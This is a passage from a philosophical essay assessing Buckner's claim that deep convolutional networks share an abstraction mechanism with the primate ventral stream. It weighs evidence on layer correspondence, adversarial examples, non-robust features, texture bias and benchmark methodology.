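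The revised account of how simple and complex cells are wired weakens the fourth premise less than one might expect. Its cells still combine inputs and then apply a threshold, which is a linear step followed by a nonlinear one. The account drops the clear division of labour between two types of unit, but the generic reading never required that division.

Timing is a bigger problem, because an ordinary DCNN lacks the cortex's *recurrent* connections, which send signals back to earlier areas or loop them within the same area. Kar and DiCarlo report that feedforward networks predict the pattern of IT activity quite well between 90 and 120 milliseconds after an image appears, but poorly to moderately between 150 and 200 milliseconds. The gap is wider for images that people and monkeys recognise better than the networks do, which suggests the later activity helps with difficult images. A recurrent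 system can still alternate linear and nonlinear steps, so the cortex and a DCNN may still belong to the same general kind. A DCNN would then be a better model of the first sweep of activity through the ventral stream than of what follows.

Buckner also requires features to be readable at matching stages of the network and the brain, and the evidence for this has become less clear since the 2014 study by Yamins, Hong and colleagues. In the trained networks that Storrs and colleagues tested, the layers that best matched V1 and IT were at about the same depth before any fitting, 59 and 56 percent of the way through. The expected order, with V1 matching an earlier layer than IT, appeared only after reweighting, at 48 percent for V1 and 70 percent for IT.

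Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used a stricter test. They replaced the activity in a network's layer with recorded brain activity and checked whether the network could still give the right answer. Every area of the ventral stream, including the early ones, corresponded best to the later layers. So whether brain areas and network layers match in the same order depends partly on how we measure the correspondence.

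Finally, the link between accuracy and resemblance to the brain has weakened. Linsley and colleagues found that networks predicted IT better as they became more accurate, until they reached about 70 percent on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Networks at that level explained about half of the neural variance. Above 70 percent, more accurate networks tended to predict IT worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on one version of ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

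The team also asked people to mark the parts of images they found useful for recognition. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other features, such as background textures.

Buckner's argument needs only a shared general mechanism, and he never claimed that every improvement in engineering would produce a better model of the brain. The newer networks still alternate linear and nonlinear steps. But because they share this alternation, it cannot explain why some of them resemble the cortex more than others. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the regions that people had marked, the networks predicted IT significantly better. The features a system learns to use therefore seem to belong in the explanation, along with the operations that find them.

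### From correlation to mechanism

Guest and Martin also object to the form of many arguments in this field. If a network works as the brain does, its activity should correlate with the brain's. Researchers find the correlation and conclude that the network works as the brain does. This inference affirms the consequent, which is a fallacy because something else could have produced the correlation. Guest and Martin compare two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. We can tell the time from either, but we cannot learn how one works by opening the other.

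Buckner can accept the point, since he follows Stinson in rejecting the inference from matching behaviour to matching mechanism. He can present his own argument as an inference to the best explanation: neuroscience gives independent reasons to expect a hierarchy of linear and nonlinear steps, a network built that way should predict neural responses better than its rivals, and it does. Guest and Martin themselves recommend starting with a claim about the mechanism and using correlations to test it. The logic of this reply works, but how much it establishes depends on whether the rivals lack the proposed mechanism, and many of the networks that researchers now compare have it.

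It is also unclear what to correlate. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), Bojana Grujičić examines the method of comparing pairwise differences that Storrs and colleagues used. She argues that different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and that nothing settles which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects.

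Storrs and colleagues' study shows how much can depend on such a choice. A network might have the same features as IT but in the wrong proportions, and it will then be a good match only if the measure allows reweighting. In their study, reweighting improved the match by 124 percent.

Transform similarity partly answers Grujičić's objection, because it allows whatever adjustments we need to map one brain onto another. In V1, Storrs and colleagues found that their networks, after training and fitting, differed from one another no more than people did, although noise in the scans makes this comparison uncertain. The answer is only partial because a mapping that works between brains might still preserve features that have nothing to do with recognition.

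Experiments that interfere with the system can do more. Kar and DiCarlo describe a 2019 study in which they and Bashivan used a network to design images that would drive chosen sites in V4. The images produced more activity at those sites than the previously known preferred stimuli could. The team could not perfectly activate one site while keeping the others quiet, and it still acted on the neurons indirectly, through images shown to the animal.

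A more direct test would be to silence a group of neurons in the brain and the corresponding units in the network, then compare the effects on recognition. In 2023 Kar and DiCarlo still listed such tests as future work, partly because the tools for controlling neurons in primates are imprecise. The tests would help show whether a network meets Cao and Yamins's criterion, since a good translation between network and brain should also match the effects of damage in one to the effects in the other.

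## Whether the abstractions networks learn are like ours

A DCNN and the ventral stream could abstract by the same kind of mechanism and still learn different abstractions. Buckner defines abstraction by how much nuisance variation a format tolerates, and a format can tolerate a lot of it by using features people ignore. Suppose a network recognises elephants by the texture of their skin. The skin looks much the same wherever the elephant stands and whichever way it faces, so the network tolerates changes of position and pose. But it will also label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". Firestone reports in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that many networks do this, while people see a cat.

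Adversarial examples are a harder case, because people often cannot see what the network is responding to. In the best-known one, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then added noise too faint for people to notice, and the network labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. Other networks often mislabel such images too, including networks with different designs and training sets, so a quirk of one network can't explain the errors.

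Buckner replied in 2018 that a DCNN is meant to explain how mammals separate categories in natural viewing, and that such images fall outside this scope. This reply works only if the features behind the gibbon label play no part when the network classifies ordinary photographs. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he defends the networks more directly, arguing that the comparison with people is often unfair and that the network's label may even be correct.

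### What people see in nonsense images

Some adversarial examples are meaningless-looking patterns, rather than altered photographs, that a network confidently labels as a bagel or a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess these labels. They showed 200 people 48 such patterns, pairing each pattern with the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. People chose the network's label 74 percent of the time. They also did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice ("pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a golden blob), when they had to choose among all 48 labels, and when the instructions were simply "What is this?"

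Zhou and Firestone explain this by distinguishing what something looks like from what it looks to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A standard network has to pick from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "none of these", so "bagel" may be the best label available for a golden blob. Buckner concludes that DCNNs may capture human judgements of resemblance without being able to tell resemblance from category membership. He adds that young children and adult chimpanzees also find this distinction difficult.

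Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported how many participants beat chance. With 48 labels, someone who matched the network on just two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed:

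| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random alternative | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73% | 50% |
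| Objects with a deceptive texture | 83% | 60% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the images. A few patterns, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", look like the object named, but on 21 of the 48 images people agreed with the network no more often than expected by chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then made the task harder by offering people alternative labels that also suited the image. For a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve, which the network calls a volcano, the choices were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten patterns treated this way, agreement with the network fell to 28.5 percent, from 49.8 percent with random alternatives. Guessing would give 25 percent. The network had been over 99 percent confident in its labels, even though it had all of these alternatives available. People therefore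 seem to use colour and outline to rule out poor labels, while the network can use the same image to select a single label. When the team substituted other patterns that the network put in the same categories, agreement could fall below chance.

So Buckner can say that some nonsense images resemble what the network calls them, but he goes too far when he says that people can generally predict its labels "with high accuracy". The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* is also more guarded than the earlier draft. It concludes that the challenge to human–machine similarity "may not be as simple as it appears", and accepts that there may be other reasons to doubt the similarity.

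None of this explains the panda. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even when forced to choose. They suggest that this may be because of the limits of our eyes or the screen, rather than how we categorise, since some alterations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Firestone describes a test of this idea by Elsayed and colleagues, who put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the alterations had to add features that also look doglike to people, and people who saw the picture briefly tended to call it a dog. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report that subtler alterations affect people too, though this effect falls far short of the network's 99.3 percent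 confidence that the panda was a gibbon.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Perhaps the network is picking up something real. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image $x$. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

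$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A feature can help a network classify images without being robust to small changes in them. Suppose every photograph of a cat contains a faint pattern that makes some pixels 1 percent brighter and others 1 percent darker, and every photograph of a dog contains the reverse pattern. If full brightness is 1, a network that adds up the pattern over 10,000 pixels gets about +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, provided the other differences between pixels cancel out. The pattern is therefore an excellent way to tell cats from dogs, but an attacker can reverse it by changing each pixel by 2 percent, which people would hardly notice.

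To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph they picked a category at random, altered the image just enough for a trained network to put it in that category, and changed the label to match. To a person, the altered photographs look mislabelled, so a picture of a dog might be marked "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

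In a stricter version, all images in a category received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on anything visible in the training images would answer incorrectly in the test. The new network still got 43.7 percent right. On a reduced set of ImageNet photographs, the scores were 87.9 percent in the first version and 64.4 percent in the stricter one. The faint alterations must therefore carry information that also helps to classify unaltered photographs.

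Their other experiment removed such features. The team first trained a network to withstand small alterations to images. For each original photograph, they took an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same response in the robust network's last hidden layer as the original. The adjusted images kept mainly the features that the robust network used. An ordinary network trained on them classified normal photographs well and also resisted attack. When the team repeated the procedure with a non-robust network as the guide, the network trained on the new images was accurate but had almost no resistance. Buckner points out that removing the fragile features also made networks less accurate on natural images, as we would expect if the features were useful.

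These results undermine Buckner's 2018 answer. If a network relies on fragile features to classify ordinary photographs, he can't dismiss those features as oddities of doctored images.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had built some that do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were as good as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

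### Real patterns, artefacts and likeness

Buckner has also proposed that some of these features fall between real patterns and noise. He calls them *artefacts*, regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. When a train passes, for example, its horn seems to drop in pitch. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. A network's fragile features may likewise be predictive but mislead us until we know where they come from.

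He connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", yet only the second seems worth investigating. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped us to notice features that were reliable guides for our ancestors. A network's fragile features have no such evolutionary history. But Quine also expected mature science to stop relying on our natural sense of similarity, so Buckner does not think we should reject these features just because we can't see them. He recommends classifying them, finding out which network designs produce which kinds, and checking whether quite different methods detect the same ones. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is some evidence that the patterns are real. The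 evidence is weak, though, because the networks have much of their training in common.

Buckner speculates that such features help AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, outperform human modellers. This is a good defence of the network's intelligence, but it weakens the claim that its abstractions resemble ours. The fragile features are not human abstractions, whether they are real patterns that people cannot detect or artefacts of the network's own processing. Ilyas and colleagues' results are therefore in tension with Zhou and Firestone's, which Buckner uses to suggest that the network sees roughly what we see.

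Buckner can keep his 2018 claim that DCNNs share a general mechanism with the ventral stream, while allowing that they may apply it to different features. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss, but nobody concludes that their colour vision works on entirely different principles. This more limited position gives no reason to expect a DCNN's category of pandas to match ours.

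### Holding people to the same scrutiny

Buckner attributes unfair comparisons between people and networks to a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*, which means taking human performance as the standard for a mental ability while exaggerating how well people perform. He first described it in research on animals. Experimenters have tested children in a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then treated the difference in results as a difference between species. He recommends examining human performance as sceptically as the performance of the animal or network it is compared with.

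Buckner responds to the complaint that networks need far more training than people do. ImageNet contains 14 million labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, or roughly 700 per category, whereas an infant seems to learn about a toy from a single encounter. Buckner argues that this one encounter supplies many examples. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve distinct images a second, so ten minutes of play provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain may then replay the experience many times during sleep and daydreaming, sometimes in new combinations. He concludes that we might fairly count the session as tens of thousands of training examples.

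The figure is a rough estimate, and Buckner admits that it is hard to decide what to count. Successive views of one toy are much less varied than 700 photographs of different toys, so they may be less useful for learning the category. Still, he cites networks that improve when trained on successive video frames, which suggests that such views are of some use.

Buckner makes a similar reply about the strange pictures researchers get when they search for the image that most excites a unit in a network. Some of these look like mixtures of animals, such as a "pig-snail". He points out that when researchers applied the technique to a neuron in a live monkey, the pictures were just as strange.

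This kind of reply can show that an argument against likeness fails. If infants also learn from thousands of views, a network's need for thousands of images does not make it unlike an infant. But it doesn't make the two alike either, since very different systems could need a lot of data. Buckner accepts this limit and says that he is not trying to establish a deep similarity between networks and human cognition.

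### Differences that survive a fair test

Firestone uses a distinction from Noam Chomsky's linguistics to separate superficial differences from deep ones. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does with that knowledge under particular constraints. A native speaker who says "I swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone recommends giving machines human limits (such as a retina), giving people the machine's limits (such as a fixed list of labels), or adapting the task to each. Buckner warns that researchers can define a competence in different ways, so a disagreement about what matters may be mistaken for a disagreement about facts.

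The preference for texture shows how hard the distinction is to apply. Firestone describes work by Geirhos and colleagues, who repainted training photographs in the styles of other images so that the cats in the set had only their shape in common. Networks trained on these pictures relied on shape and classified the cat with elephant skin as a cat. Firestone takes this to show that DCNNs could always have used shape but did not need to. However, researchers who taught a chimpanzee sign language because it could not pronounce English were removing an obstacle to performance, whereas Geirhos and colleagues changed what the networks knew by retraining them. Their result shows that the architecture can support a more human-like abstraction, but not that the standard networks already had one. Greater accuracy has not closed the gap either, since the most accurate networks that Linsley, Feng and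 Serre compared in 2025 relied increasingly on cues such as background textures.

Firestone's clearest example of a deep difference is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine DCNNs on simple drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two objects touched or one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on the same-shape task, which people find trivial. Neither human limits nor a restricted list of answers can explain this, because people did better and had the same two answers as the networks. This fits Buckner's view that a DCNN models one component of intelligence and may need others, though the result concerns the networks of that period.

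### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues make a much broader case against the likeness between deep networks and human vision. They argue that the networks account for "almost no" findings from psychological research on vision, and that high scores for predicting brain activity and behaviour have hidden this. Most of those scores come from images in which many features vary together. Faces, for example, tend to share a colour and texture as well as a shape, so a network that responds to texture could predict activity in a brain that responds to shape.

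A controlled experiment would vary these features separately, for example by comparing photographs with line drawings of the same objects. Bowers and colleagues complain that researchers often discard the comparison even when such data exist. Brain-Score is a widely used set of tests for ranking networks by their similarity to the brain. It includes an experiment with both photographs and drawings but averages the results over all conditions, so the average can't show whether a network handles drawings as people do.

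This criticism affects Buckner because some of his best evidence is that DCNNs predict neural responses. In their 2014 study, Yamins, Hong and colleagues put objects on random backgrounds, which removed one misleading cue but did not separate an object's shape from its surface. Buckner can answer that he never offered DCNNs as complete models of human vision, so a long list of unexplained findings does not refute his view. This answer is less convincing for findings about shape, which is central to how people recognise objects and therefore to the ability he wants to explain.

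Firestone objects to rankings such as Brain-Score for a different reason. A small child would probably get a low score for behaviour despite having a human brain. This is a reason to distrust the ranking but not controlled experiments, which researchers can adapt to the child. For example, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.
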